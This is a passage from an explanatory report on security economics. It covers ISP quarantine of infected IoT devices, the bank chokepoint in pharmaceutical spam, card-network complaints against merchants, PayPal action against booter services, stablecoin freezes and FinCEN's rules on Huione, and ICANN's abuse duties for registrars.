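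In its message, the ISP asked customers to identify their connected devices, change the devices' passwords, restart them, reset the router and change the router's password. Of the 50 notified customers who answered the survey, 12 completed all five steps and 46 took at least one. Many chose their own solution, such as unplugging the device, and one person took the device to a recycling centre. Following more of the steps raised the chance of success, but receiving the notice mattered more than following it closely. The ISP could only give generic advice because it could not tell which device was infected, and owners may have known better what would work in their homes.

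The three comparisons give the following results, with the number of customers in brackets.

| | Quarantine | Email only | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2017–2018 | 92% (40) | 77% (40) | 74% (43) |
| Vulnerable devices, 2017 | 87% (247) | 75% (169) | 53% (1,000) |
| Mirai, 2019, survey respondents | 90% (39) | 73% (11) | 51% (45) |

Quarantine has the higher success rate in every comparison, and that rate varies little. The rate without notice varies much more, so the apparent benefit ranges from 18 to 39 percentage points. The rate may have been lower in 2019 partly because Rodríguez and colleagues applied a stricter test, which counted any suspicious scanning from the customer's address as a failure, even if other malware caused it.

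The evidence on email is harder to interpret. Email made no detectable difference in the first trial but a clear difference for vulnerable devices, and the 2019 figure comes from 11 people. Email probably prompts some customers to act and costs an ISP very little, so it seems a reasonable second choice where quarantine is unavailable.

These success rates may not apply to newer botnets. Çetin and colleagues expected clean-up to become harder once malware could survive a restart, and the first examples had appeared by 2018. The television boxes in the XCPE botnet were infected before they were sold, so changing a password would probably not have helped their owners. Disconnecting the box would still work, and quarantine gives people a strong reason to do it.

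### Why ISPs quarantine so few customers

In the study of vulnerable devices, the ISP had around 2 million broadband customers, but its walled garden could hold only 100 at a time. If 1 percent of customers had an infected machine and each spent one day in quarantine, quarantining them all once would take 200 days. The ISP gave malware infections priority and used only the remaining places for vulnerable devices.

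Incomplete infection reports also limit quarantining. In the first Mirai trial, the darknet detected about 150 infected addresses a day on the ISP's consumer network, but the Shadowserver feed included only around a tenth as many. The ISP used only that feed to decide whom to quarantine, so on any given day it did not know about most of the infections. A clearing house such as AbuseHUB could help if it adds sources that an ISP lacks.

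Quarantine also creates work for the provider. The 1,208 customers in the 2018 study generated 1,575 forms, 2,027 emails and 966 conversations with the help desk, or nearly four contacts per customer. About 27 percent asked for additional help, and 7 percent wanted a paid technician. In the first Mirai trial, around half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who received only an email.

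The calls may not be the main obstacle. An ISP reported in 2007 that each incoming call cost EUR 8, and at that rate those 966 conversations would have cost less than EUR 8,000 over six months. That figure excludes abuse-handling staff and the cost of building and running the system, and quarantining every infected customer would cost more. Wider use of self-release could reduce the cost, since customers who released themselves did almost as well as those who waited for staff.

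Losing customers is a more serious worry. In the 2018 study, about 10 percent complained about the disruption and 3 percent threatened to cancel. Some were running small businesses on a consumer subscription, and two shop owners said they had to close until the problem was solved. Çetin and colleagues do not know how many customers left. But nearly everybody in the market already has broadband, so new customers are expensive to win, and the threat of cancellations alone may discourage an ISP from quarantining them.

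When Rodríguez and colleagues asked quarantined customers directly what they thought of the ISP's approach, 24 of 39 were satisfied. Twelve suggested a warning before disconnection, and seven wanted the abuse team, which did not work at weekends, to be easier to reach. Both changes would be fairly cheap, although a warning would leave the infected device online for longer.

The basic problem is still that the ISP pays for quarantine while much of the benefit goes to others. Çetin and colleagues report in the first Mirai study that only a fraction of ISPs had a walled garden, and suggest that governments may need to make ISPs partly liable. An ISP that quarantines infected customers can lose them to ISPs that don't, but angry customers would gain little by switching if every ISP did it.

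## Which part of the spam business was hardest to replace?

Quarantining customers takes infected machines away from criminals, but around 2011 such machines were cheap to replace. Levchenko and colleagues give a market price of roughly $200 per thousand infected computers in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. At the Western price, a criminal could have bought one replacement machine for each of the 1,208 customers in the 2018 walled garden study for about $240.

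A spam business needed domain names, servers, a supplier of goods and a way to take card payments. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that the bank handling the card payments would be the hardest of these to replace.

### How affiliate programmes divided the work

Affiliate programmes arranged payment and delivery for their advertisers, or affiliates. They also supplied ready-made shop designs, a shopping cart, customer service and visitor statistics.

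*PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analysed databases leaked from three pharmaceutical programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, during a feud between their owners. The records cover more than $185 million in sales. Most affiliates sold very little. The median GlavMed affiliate earned $292 a year, while the five most successful across the programmes each made over $1 million in twelve months.

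Paying affiliates by commission limits the risk for both sides. Thomas, Huang and colleagues point out in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* that an affiliate has no money tied up in stock and can move to another programme if one fails. The programme pays only for advertising that produces sales.

Many spammers also depended on the same payment arrangements. Affiliates often managed their own domain names and web pages, but all their customers paid through the programme. If a registrar suspended a domain name, one affiliate lost some visitors, whereas more than a thousand affiliates would have been unable to earn commissions if GlavMed had lost its ability to take cards.

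### Following nearly a billion links

The study began with 969 million web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from outside partners, including anti-spam companies, and others from spam bots that the researchers ran under controlled conditions. Many addresses led to the same sites, and millions of the domain names were decoys that the Rustock botnet sent to clutter blacklists.

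The researchers' crawler opened the links in a real browser, followed any redirects and saved the page a customer would have seen. A second crawler recorded the servers behind each domain name. The crawled domains accounted for 98 percent of the web addresses.

Software then grouped pages with similar code. The researchers used words such as Viagra, Rolex and Microsoft to find shops selling pharmaceuticals, imitation luxury goods or software, and assigned the shops to programmes by features their pages shared. This reduced 69,002 domain names to 45 programmes and brands.

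A shop's website does not show which bank handles its payments, so the researchers had to place orders to find out. They attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer gave them its transaction records, which identify the acquiring bank by number. Of these orders, 76 were authorised and 56 went through to final payment. All but seven of the paid orders arrived. The researchers bought only non-prescription health products, imitation goods and software for which they already had a licence, and they paid no programme more than $277.

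In the Pharmacy Express example, the crawlers identified the registrar and the servers. The researchers compared pages and found that the shop's domain was one of about 14,400 selling under the same brand. Payment for their order went to Azerigazbank. They assumed that this bank handled payments for all the brand's other domains, since purchases from different sites of the same programme almost always went to the same bank.

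### What it would cost to lose each supplier

Levchenko and colleagues judged an intervention by the effort it requires and by its business impact (the replacement cost plus the revenue lost in the meantime). They could not measure these precisely, but argued that the differences between suppliers were large enough to outweigh the uncertainty. The table compares three kinds of supplier, weighting each domain by the amount of spam that advertised it.

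| Supplier | Largest share | Alternatives | Cost of a replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | NauNet, Russia: almost 40% of domains | About 900 registrars for generic endings | Often under $1 per domain in bulk | Minutes |
| Hosting company | Evolva Telecom, Romania: just over 10% of web servers | Thousands of companies and millions of hacked machines | From about $30 a month | Available on demand |
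| Acquiring bank | Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan: over 60% of payments; top three banks: over 95% | Few banks willing to accept high-risk merchants | Setup fees, plus any money the old bank keeps | Days or weeks |

Registrars and hosting were concentrated, as banks were. The sites behind more than 80 percent of the spam were hosted on 100 IP addresses. Those addresses were a weaker target than their share suggests, because a spammer who lost one could quickly rent another, and 2,336 more were already in use, many of them for the same programmes. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that spammers also adapted quickly when registrars acted.

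Banks were the hardest part of the spam business to replace. There were thousands of banks, but far fewer would knowingly accept merchants the industry calls high-risk. Opening an account directly with a bank involved checks by the bank, the card network and a payment processor. Some processors let merchants use the processor's own account instead, but the researchers found none that would do so in less than five days.

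Losing the old account could also be expensive. *Priceless*, by McCoy and colleagues, explains that providers of high-risk accounts commonly hold back 10 percent of a merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A merchant accused of a crime may never get this money back.

*PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy and colleagues, shows that the RX-Promotion programme took in $7.8 million between March and September 2010, or about $36,000 a day. If its processor held back 10 percent of sales for 180 days, it would have owed RX-Promotion about $650,000 at any one time. Two weeks without card payments would have cost the programme another $510,000 in sales.

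Lost sales overstate the lost profit, because direct costs such as commissions and supplies took 71 percent of revenue, and the programme would have avoided most of these on orders it never received. The loss over two weeks would be closer to $150,000, plus any of the $650,000 that the processor kept. By comparison, RX-Promotion spent $114,000 on domain names and $66,000 on servers and hosting in all seven months. Affiliates paid for some domains and hosting themselves, so the full cost was higher, but they did not have to replace everything at once.

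The goods were not an obvious weak point. The orders came from 13 suppliers, and Levchenko and colleagues thought others would be easy to find.

### How solid is the 95 percent figure?

Virus Bulletin's headline, *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), is broader than the finding, which covers only spam for pharmaceuticals, imitation luxury goods and software. Those categories accounted for 38 percent of the addresses in the study. The researchers left out pornography and gambling, and according to the article, much spam does not directly sell anything.

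The bank data come from the 76 authorised purchases, which led to 13 banks according to the paper's text and 14 according to its list. Adding up the programmes at each bank gives about 62 percent of spam volume for Azerigazbank, 18 percent for St. Kitts & Nevis Anguilla National Bank and 15 percent for DnB Nord in Latvia.

The St. Kitts share depends heavily on the assumption that each programme used one bank. The list connects that bank to only six small brands, which together accounted for less than 1 percent of the spam volume. Nearly all of the 18 percent comes from other brands of the same programme, ZedCash. The assumption is reasonable, since most purchases of herbal products and imitation goods went through St. Kitts, but it makes the 95 percent partly an inference.

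The leaked databases give more reason for caution. GlavMed and SpamIt, which had the same owner, used 21 payment providers over about three years, although three of these handled 84 percent of revenue. Several providers may use the same bank, so there may have been fewer than 21 banks. Still, this shows that a large programme could have other arrangements ready if one failed, which would greatly reduce the time it spent without payments. RX-Promotion, by contrast, relied on one large processor for almost everything.

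The test purchases also cover only Visa. At GlavMed and SpamIt, Visa payments made up about 67 percent of revenue, Mastercard 23 percent and American Express 6 percent. Losing Visa would therefore have been very damaging, but the study does not show which banks handled the other payments.

More seriously, spam volume is a poor measure of sales. In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated sales from order numbers. Many programmes numbered their orders consecutively, so if two test orders had numbers 500 apart, customers had placed 499 orders in between. The table combines their estimates for January and February 2011 with the spam volumes and banks from the earlier study.

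| Programme | Share of spam volume | Orders per day | Bank in the earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| RX-Promotion | 24.9% | 227 | Azerigazbank |
| Pharmacy Express | 23.5% | 261 | Azerigazbank |
| GlavMed | 10.3% | 582 | Azerigazbank |
| EvaPharmacy | 8.7% | 887 | DnB Nord |
| Online Pharmacy | 5.2% | 192 | DnB Nord |
| Royal Software | 0.8% | 443 | Latvia Savings |
| EuroSoft | 0.5% | 749 | Latvia Savings |
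| DrugRevenue | under 0.1% | 323 | Banks in Georgia and Mauritius |
| SoftSales | under 0.1% | 49 | Two Latvian banks, including Latvia Savings |

Among these nine programmes, Azerigazbank has about 79 percent of the spam volume but only 29 percent of the orders. DnB Nord also has 29 percent of the orders, and Latvia Savings has about a third. Three banks still account for about 90 percent of orders, but the largest by this measure is Latvia Savings, which had less than 2 percent of the spam volume in the original study.

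This comparison is rough because it leaves out ZedCash, whose numbering was too complicated to use, and ignores the value of each order. Kanich and colleagues also counted attempted orders, some of which banks will have declined, and included customers who arrived through search engines instead of spam. But the comparison suggests that the concentration in a few banks is real, though their ranking depends on what one measures. Anyone who wanted to reduce the programmes' income, not just the spam, should have paid much more attention to Latvia Savings.

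### Many programmes soon changed banks

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Around 25 January 2011, RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien (the programme behind Pharmacy Express) moved from Azerigazbank to Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan. These three programmes accounted for about 59 percent of the spam volume. EvaPharmacy and two smaller programmes moved to B&N Bank in Russia, while several software sellers rotated among banks in Latvia and Germany. Others, including ZedCash's herbal and imitation brands, kept the same banks.

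The researchers argue that these moves support their conclusion, because every bank except Bank Standard had already appeared in their purchases. This is good evidence that few banks would take the business. Thomas and colleagues cite a later count of 25 banks serving 40 leading programmes.

It is weaker evidence that changing banks was slow or expensive. The orders do not show whether the programmes lost sales during the move, or how long they had prepared for it. Three competitors moved to the same bank at about the same time, which may mean that they shared a payment processor that arranged the change for all of them. If so, the processor had to do the hard work of finding a bank only once.

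### A blacklist for card issuers

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the acquiring banks would work quickly enough, since a programme might find a new bank before the old one acted. The sales might also be legal in the bank's own country. One bank did respond to the publicity. Virus Bulletin reported that by 25 May 2011, about a week after the first news reports, DnB Nord's Norwegian parent company had confirmed that it no longer worked with the customer concerned.

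The researchers instead proposed that US card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to a list of acquiring banks. The banks would do this only for purchases made without the physical card, and only in some categories of goods. Issuing banks already receive the information they need to do this. Each approval request includes the acquiring bank's number, its country and a merchant category code for the type of business, as McCoy and colleagues describe in *Priceless*.

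Investigators would keep the list up to date through test purchases. One successful purchase can reveal a programme's new bank, while the programme needs days or weeks to open another account, so investigators could act faster than the spammers. This advantage would be smaller if a programme had several accounts ready or learned to recognise test purchases. Almost half of the study's failed orders were placed with ZedCash, and the researchers suspected that the number of their orders had raised concerns about fraud there.

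Refusing payments had a precedent, because US card issuers had already begun to block some online gambling payments. The researchers also saw a legal basis for refusing payments for regulated medicines, imitation brands and pirated software. The law was less clear on herbal products, which accounted for about 13 percent of the spam volume. The researchers expected significant political difficulties.

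The plan also depends on sellers using the correct category code. Most did so in 2010, when every software purchase had the code for software shops and 85 percent of pharmacy purchases had the code for pharmacies. Levchenko and colleagues suggest the reason was Visa's large fines on banks for mislabelled accounts. But if issuers refused payments because of the code, sellers would have a much stronger reason to use a false one. Thomas and colleagues later described sellers who labelled pharmaceuticals as cosmetics or groceries.

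Greenline, a small pharmacy programme, was already labelling its sales as electronics and banking with Wells Fargo. Refusing all online electronics payments to a large American bank would harm many honest shops to stop one programme with 0.4 percent of the spam volume, whereas few legitimate purchases by Americans would probably be lost by refusing pharmacy payments to a bank in Azerbaijan. The blacklist was practical mainly because most of the spam trade used small foreign banks. A programme that could open an account at a larger bank and mislabel its sales would be much harder to block.

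## What happened when spam merchants lost their card processing?

From November 2011, brand owners complained to Visa about individual merchant accounts, through which sellers receive card payments. This was narrower than a blacklist for card issuers, which would have blocked payments to whole banks. *Priceless* followed what happened to the sellers. Over about two years, McCoy and colleagues attempted 676 purchases from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 programmes selling pirated software, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints against more than 25 programmes.

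### From a test purchase to a closed account

To start a complaint, the brand owner or its investigator makes a test purchase to identify the acquiring bank and the merchant account. The brand owner sends this evidence to the card network, which forwards the complaint to the acquiring bank with a warning about fines. The bank can contest the complaint, but otherwise it must stop the sales or pay rising fines. The process requires no judge or police officer, as co-author Stefan Savage told Krebs on Security (2012).

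Visa had tightened its rules shortly before the complaints began. In June 2011 it classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines. It also required banks to have $100 million in equity capital before they took on new high-risk online merchants. Banks therefore already had reasons to drop these customers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the complaints.

In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers inferred this from their own purchases, which never went through the account again. PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, took longer. It had one account at a bank in Mauritius and another at a bank in Georgia, and lost both within two months of complaints in November 2011. It opened a new account at each bank, lost those after more complaints, and moved to two banks in China.

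### Where the next payment went

McCoy and colleagues identified 233 accounts that had stopped appearing in their purchases, 48 of them after a known complaint. For each account, they checked what happened the next time they bought from the same programme.

| Next purchase from the programme | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
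| Went through a different bank, on an account already seen | 11% | 27% |
| Went through a different bank, on a new account | 35% | 42% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

After a complaint, programmes' next payments went through a different bank 69 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when an account disappeared without a complaint. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But complaints barely changed how often purchases stopped succeeding altogether. That happened with 10 of the 48 accounts that had complaints, compared with about nine expected at the rate for accounts without complaints.

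Changing banks could still be expensive. McCoy and colleagues say that the programme would probably lose the revenue its old bank had held back, which in many cases could exceed $1 million. However, in 27 percent of cases the programme switched to an account at another bank that the researchers had already seen. These programmes probably had a backup account ready, so the interruption may have been short. One of them, 33Drugs, used accounts at four banks over the same six months.

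The table may also understate what complaints achieved. Some of the 185 accounts may have closed because of complaints the researchers did not know about. The table counts accounts rather than programmes, so a programme that loses four accounts in a row and then closes adds three successful moves and one failure. That is a failure rate of 25 percent, even though the complaints put the programme out of business.

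### Why it mattered to pursue every software seller

Software sellers did worse than pharmacies. Purchases stopped succeeding for 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew a complaint, or 38 percent, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't. For pharmacies, the rate was 13 percent with a complaint and 18 percent without one. With only 16 software accounts, the difference could easily be due to chance, but other evidence suggests that the campaign against software sellers was unusually effective.

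Most software programmes had shared four banks until November 2011. A large software company then complained about all the programmes and about each new account they opened. McCoy and colleagues argue that a bank specialising in high-risk merchants may accept an occasional complaint, but has no reason to take a customer whose account is certain to bring one within weeks. If a company complains about only some sellers, the bank can keep earning from the others.

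Messages from the programmes support this account. In late November, one called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had "stopped working" and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. The purchase records also support the account for some sellers. One programme accepted 1 of the researchers' 25 orders, and another accepted 1 of 14.

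OEMPay's announcement is fairly strong evidence, because a programme loses money when it tells affiliates to send their customers elsewhere. The forum member exaggerated, since at least two programmes survived. One of the four banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, collapsed at about this time in an unrelated banking crisis, so the software trade would have had some trouble even without the complaints.

Pharmacy programmes mostly kept selling, but their costs rose. In June 2012 the manager of one programme wrote that Visa had begun imposing fines of $25,000 for each domain selling certain branded drugs, and that every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. The manager was explaining poor service to affiliates and so had some reason to blame Visa. But Savage also wrote, in a comment below the Krebs on Security article, that fees for new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled and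 that two of the programmes, RxPayouts and CashAdmin, had essentially shut down.

### How the merchants adapted

Many sellers tried to stop investigators from completing purchases. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned new buyers during the study, and others asked for identity documents or accepted only existing customers. These checks made complaints harder to prepare but also drove away real customers. After RxPayouts began asking for photo identification, one affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Screening also makes the study's results harder to interpret, because a refused order may mean that the seller recognised the researchers, not that it had lost its bank.

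Only the brand owner has standing to complain about a counterfeit, so the two surviving software programmes dropped the complaining company's products and kept their accounts. Pharmacies similarly began to replace Viagra with pills sold under the name of its active ingredient. Cutting off card processing this way depends on a trademark owner with a reason to act, and a buyer who receives a dangerous pill with no brand name has no trademark owner to complain to the card networks.

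Other merchants gave their banks a false description of their business. After Visa classed the pharmacy category codes as high-risk, the share of pharmacy payments with a false code rose from little more than 10 percent in 2010 to almost 50 percent in the study's last eight months, and to nearly 70 percent in the last two. Merchants could lose these accounts more easily, because a false code breaks the card network's rules whatever the merchant sells, so a complaint no longer had to come from a brand owner.

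Moving away from cards was the least successful response. Programmes tried money transfers, PayPal, cash on delivery and Bitcoin, but most of these were unfamiliar to American customers, and Savage wrote that sales fell roughly tenfold.

### A permanent complaint scheme

In January 2012, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade association, launched RogueBlock, a scheme that made such complaints routine. Brand owners report shops through an online portal. The IACC removes duplicates, identifies the most valuable targets and sends the reports to partners such as Visa, Mastercard and PayPal.

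The scheme has closed more than 5,000 merchant accounts and affected over 200,000 websites, according to the IACC's undated description, *RogueBlock*. These figures do not show how many sellers stopped selling. If RogueBlock's targets behaved like those in *Priceless*, the seller opened another account after about four in five closures, so many of the 5,000 accounts may have belonged to the same sellers.

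The complaints also created a market for people who could get around them. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators" who obtained card processing for counterfeit shops, screened out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. When McCoy and three colleagues traced payments for counterfeit goods in a later study, the merchants quickly took evasive action, according to APWG, an anti-phishing group that gave the study an award. Counterfeit sellers now had to pay a specialist for card processing they had once arranged more directly. But a specialist can spread the cost of finding new banks across many clients, so each closure costs a seller less.

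### PayPal and the denial-of-service trade

Investigators did not always need a test purchase. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, worked with PayPal and the FBI against booters, which are websites that flood a target, usually a home connection or gaming server, with traffic for a monthly fee. Many booters relied on PayPal, and one, Asylum Stresser, received over 99 percent of its revenue through it. Asylum Stresser took in only about $35,000 in 18 months, so it could hardly have afforded a card account of its own, at a cost of at least $25,000.

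To pay, a customer clicked through from the booter's site to a PayPal page whose code contained an identifier for the booter's account. The researchers wrote software that collected these identifiers without completing a payment. They monitored the booters for about six weeks in spring 2014 and then began to report the accounts. PayPal investigated and restricted them, which also froze any money in them.

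Among the 23 booters in the analysis, the average life of an account fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. Before the reports, 70 to 80 percent of them could accept PayPal on a given day. That share dropped to around 50 percent within two days and later to about 10 percent, then fluctuated between 10 and 30 percent. Seven of the 23 closed. Some of the others replaced accounts as fast as they lost them, including one that went through 22 in under seven weeks.

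The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had selected booters for which PayPal was working at least half the time, so some decline was likely anyway, but probably not such a sharp fall within two days of the first reports. The longer-term effect is less certain because the observations ended after about seven weeks, which Karami and colleagues say was too short to tell whether the method would keep working.

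Most of the remaining booters turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin, which seems to have been a poor substitute at first. Under 2 percent of registered users bought a subscription at Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, compared with 15 percent at Asylum Stresser and 23 percent at another booter, both of which accepted PayPal. Lizard Stresser had received a lot of publicity, so many of its users may have registered out of curiosity. But 42 of its 225 support requests were about paying with PayPal.

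Losing PayPal appears to have made booters less convenient and closed some of them, but the trade survived. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that such interventions moved booters' payments from cards to cryptocurrency. When police seized the domains of the 48 largest booters in December 2022, about as many others were still operating.

### Did cryptocurrency remove the control point?

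Bitcoin has no issuer or acquiring bank that could refuse a payment. That did little to help spam merchants in 2012, because their customers wanted to pay by card. Savage expected exceptions when the payer was frightened or highly motivated, as with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Cryptocurrency weakened card processing as a control point most in crimes like these.

Cryptocurrency also brought in new intermediaries. Exchanges convert it into ordinary money, and other companies issue stablecoins, tokens whose value is tied to a currency, usually the dollar. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens in any wallet, so they can stop money after it has left the victim without first finding the criminal's bank.

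A complaint about a merchant account typically took weeks to have an effect, but stablecoin issuers began freezing stolen money within an hour of a theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the thieves took about $6.36 billion and that two analytics firms attributed the attack to a North Korean hacking unit. Tether froze $971 million of its stablecoin 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million of its own three minutes later. Tether's total later rose above $1.5 billion, according to Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026), so the two companies together froze more than a third of the stolen money.

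The thieves kept most of the rest because it was in bitcoin and ether, which nobody can freeze in this way. Estimates of what they still held range from $2.4 billion (analytics firm TRM Labs, cited by Novaknown) to $3.3 billion (crypto research regulation lab, 2026, *monetary blueprint #14*). Freezing was also unusually easy to justify because the theft was enormous and immediately public. A person who loses their savings to a scam may not realise it for weeks, and by then the money may be in another currency.

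Stablecoin issuers also know little about most people who hold their tokens, because the tokens pass from wallet to wallet without the issuer's involvement. In June 2026, US agencies proposed identity checks only for issuers' direct customers and provisionally rejected wider checks as unfeasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). An acquiring bank, by contrast, has a contract with the merchant, either directly or through a processor.

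Exchanges may be better placed to see who is cashing out. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, has ordered US financial institutions to restrict certain transfers involving the exchange MEXC from 9 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Transfer Restrictions to Jan. 9, 2027* (2026). But Pape (2026) reports in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* that in October 2026 the agency abandoned proposed rules on mixers, which pool cryptocurrency to hide its origin, and on wallets that users control themselves. US policy is therefore not moving consistently towards tighter control.

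### Huione and its successors

The US action against Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, tested whether governments could cut off a company that handled cryptocurrency for criminals. Huione ran a payment company, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace where merchants sold money laundering services and tools for scams. It received at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025, according to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025). FinCEN links only about $340 million of this specifically to North Korea and online scams, so the public evidence accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

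FinCEN regards Huione as a knowing participant, so the intermediaries in this case are the US banks that could give it access to dollars. Foreign institutions use correspondent accounts to make payments through another country's banks. From 17 November 2025, FinCEN's rule prohibited US banks from keeping these accounts for Huione. The banks must also take reasonable steps to stop Huione from using other foreign banks' accounts. Huione's payment company, Huione Pay, had objected that it was independent of the group and was fixing its compliance problems, but FinCEN found no evidence of independence.

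Huione had already tried to escape one control point, the stablecoin issuer. In July 2024 an issuer froze more than $29 million in a Huione wallet, and two months later Huione launched its own stablecoin, which it advertised as "unfreezable". Yet its wallets still handled over $10 billion in Tether's stablecoin in about seven weeks in May and June 2025, according to an analysis that FinCEN cites. Some of that may be the same money moving several times, but Huione still depended heavily on a token that Tether could freeze, probably because far more people would accept it than Huione's own.

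Changing names was more useful. Cambodia's central bank had revoked Huione Pay's licence by March 2025, and in June it licensed another company, H-Pay. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) reports that by November, H-Pay's signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches, and a Huione hotline had told a journalist to use H-Pay's app. After the messaging service Telegram reportedly banned the Huione marketplace, the marketplace announced that it was closing and sent customers to a competitor, Tudou Guarantee. It had already bought a stake in Tudou, so it had a backup ready, as 33Drugs did with its four banks.

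By December 2025, soon after the US rule took effect, H-Pay had nonetheless suffered a bank run, and a note on its door offered depositors a plan for delayed payment. FinCEN does not show that the rule caused the run. Cambodia's central bank also reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026.

On 23 June 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned nine people and 26 entities linked to Prince Group, a Cambodian network accused of running scam compounds, as AMBCrypto's *US Treasury targets Huione workaround as FinCEN moves against H-Pay* reports. At the same time, FinCEN proposed extending its Huione rule to H-Pay and any "successor entity", meaning anyone who takes over Huione's assets or continues its business under a new name. Comments on the proposal closed on 2 August, after FinCEN extended the deadline (FinCEN, 2026).

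The wider definition could save FinCEN from writing a new rule after every change of name, much as the software company did not let sellers start afresh with each new account. But someone still has to recognise the successor. FinCEN had no data on how often it would need to name one, so it assumed a 50 percent chance in any given year when estimating the cost.

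## Can registrars and hosting companies stop abuse?

Levchenko and colleagues considered registrars and hosting companies weak control points because a spammer could replace a domain name or a server within minutes. But these companies can also act within minutes, and they can stop harms that banks don't see, such as a web page that steals passwords.

### Who can switch off what

A registrar or registry can suspend a domain name but cannot delete the files on the web server. The hosting provider can delete the files, but the criminal keeps the domain name and can point it at another server.

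If a criminal registered the domain name, Bayer and colleagues recommend that both the registrar and the host act. If a legitimate site was hacked, they recommend contacting the site's operator and then the host, without taking action against the domain name. How much the host can do depends on what it sells. In shared hosting, many customers use one machine and the host maintains its software, so the host can fix the vulnerability. A customer who rents an unmanaged server controls all the software, so the host may only be able to pass on the complaint or disconnect the machine.

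The right choice also varies with the type of crime. In the 2021 data, criminals had registered the vast majority of domains used to send spam or control botnets. But about 41 percent of the domains that distributed malware probably belonged to victims of hacking, as did 42 percent of abused domains under European country endings. A European registry that suspended every reported domain would therefore often punish a victim.

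### Spammers moved from .cn to .ru

For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could register a .cn domain for one yuan, or about 10 to 15 US cents, with very little paperwork. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began requiring paper documents and restricted registrations by individuals. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, about $10. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) used spam traps, a blacklist and registration records to track what spammers did next.

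New spam registrations under .cn almost vanished within days. Much of the drop came before the registry announced the change, so some spammers may have had advance warning. They turned to .ru, and by mid-January 2010 they were registering as many domains there as they previously had under .cn. The links in the spam changed later, because spammers had a stock of working .cn domains, which they used for about six weeks before switching to .ru within a week. The total volume of spam did not change.

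The new rules worked well for .cn but did almost nothing for people who received spam. Liu and colleagues think a higher minimum price for domains worldwide would probably slow spammers down, but would also make domains more expensive for everyone else. They think raising the price for a single domain ending has little effect.

The second intervention they studied targeted individual shops. eNom, a registrar with over 8 percent of the world market, agreed in September 2010 to let LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies, identify illegal ones among its customers. Liu and colleagues had a list of 1,223 .com domains at eNom that led to pharmacies and had appeared in spam between 20 September and 31 October. eNom suspended 825 of them (67 percent). Another 151 moved to other registrars, including 100 domains of the RX-Promotion programme that went to a single competitor within three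 days.

Liu and colleagues regard the suspended domains as real losses to the spammers. These losses were probably small, because eNom suspended most of the domains on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers stopped collecting them from spam. Earlier research on the Storm botnet had found that spammers used a domain for less than six days on average. eNom was the registrar for only 9 percent of the pharmacy domains on the researchers' full list, so most of the trade did not need to react.

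### ICANN's duty to act on abuse

A spammer who leaves one strict registrar can choose from about a thousand others, which is an argument for imposing a duty on all of them. ICANN can do this through its contracts with registrars and with the registries for generic endings such as .com. Since 5 April 2024, these contracts have required registrars to stop or disrupt abuse when they have actionable evidence of it. Abuse here means phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these.

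The duty would not have stopped Pharmacy Express, because selling pills through spam is not on the list and the shop's domain name ended in .ru, a country-code ending. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) notes that the registries for these endings have no contract with ICANN on handling abuse, so their procedures depend on local law and their own policies.

In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations and resolved 154, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains. After two years, the totals were nearly 530 investigations and more than 25,000 suspended domains, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary of ICANN's figures by the registrar NiceNIC. Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden* reports that blocklists were adding around 4,000 recently registered generic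 domains a day in late September 2025, so the two-year total equals about six days of these additions. This comparison probably understates the effect of the duty, since registrars may suspend many more domains to avoid being investigated.

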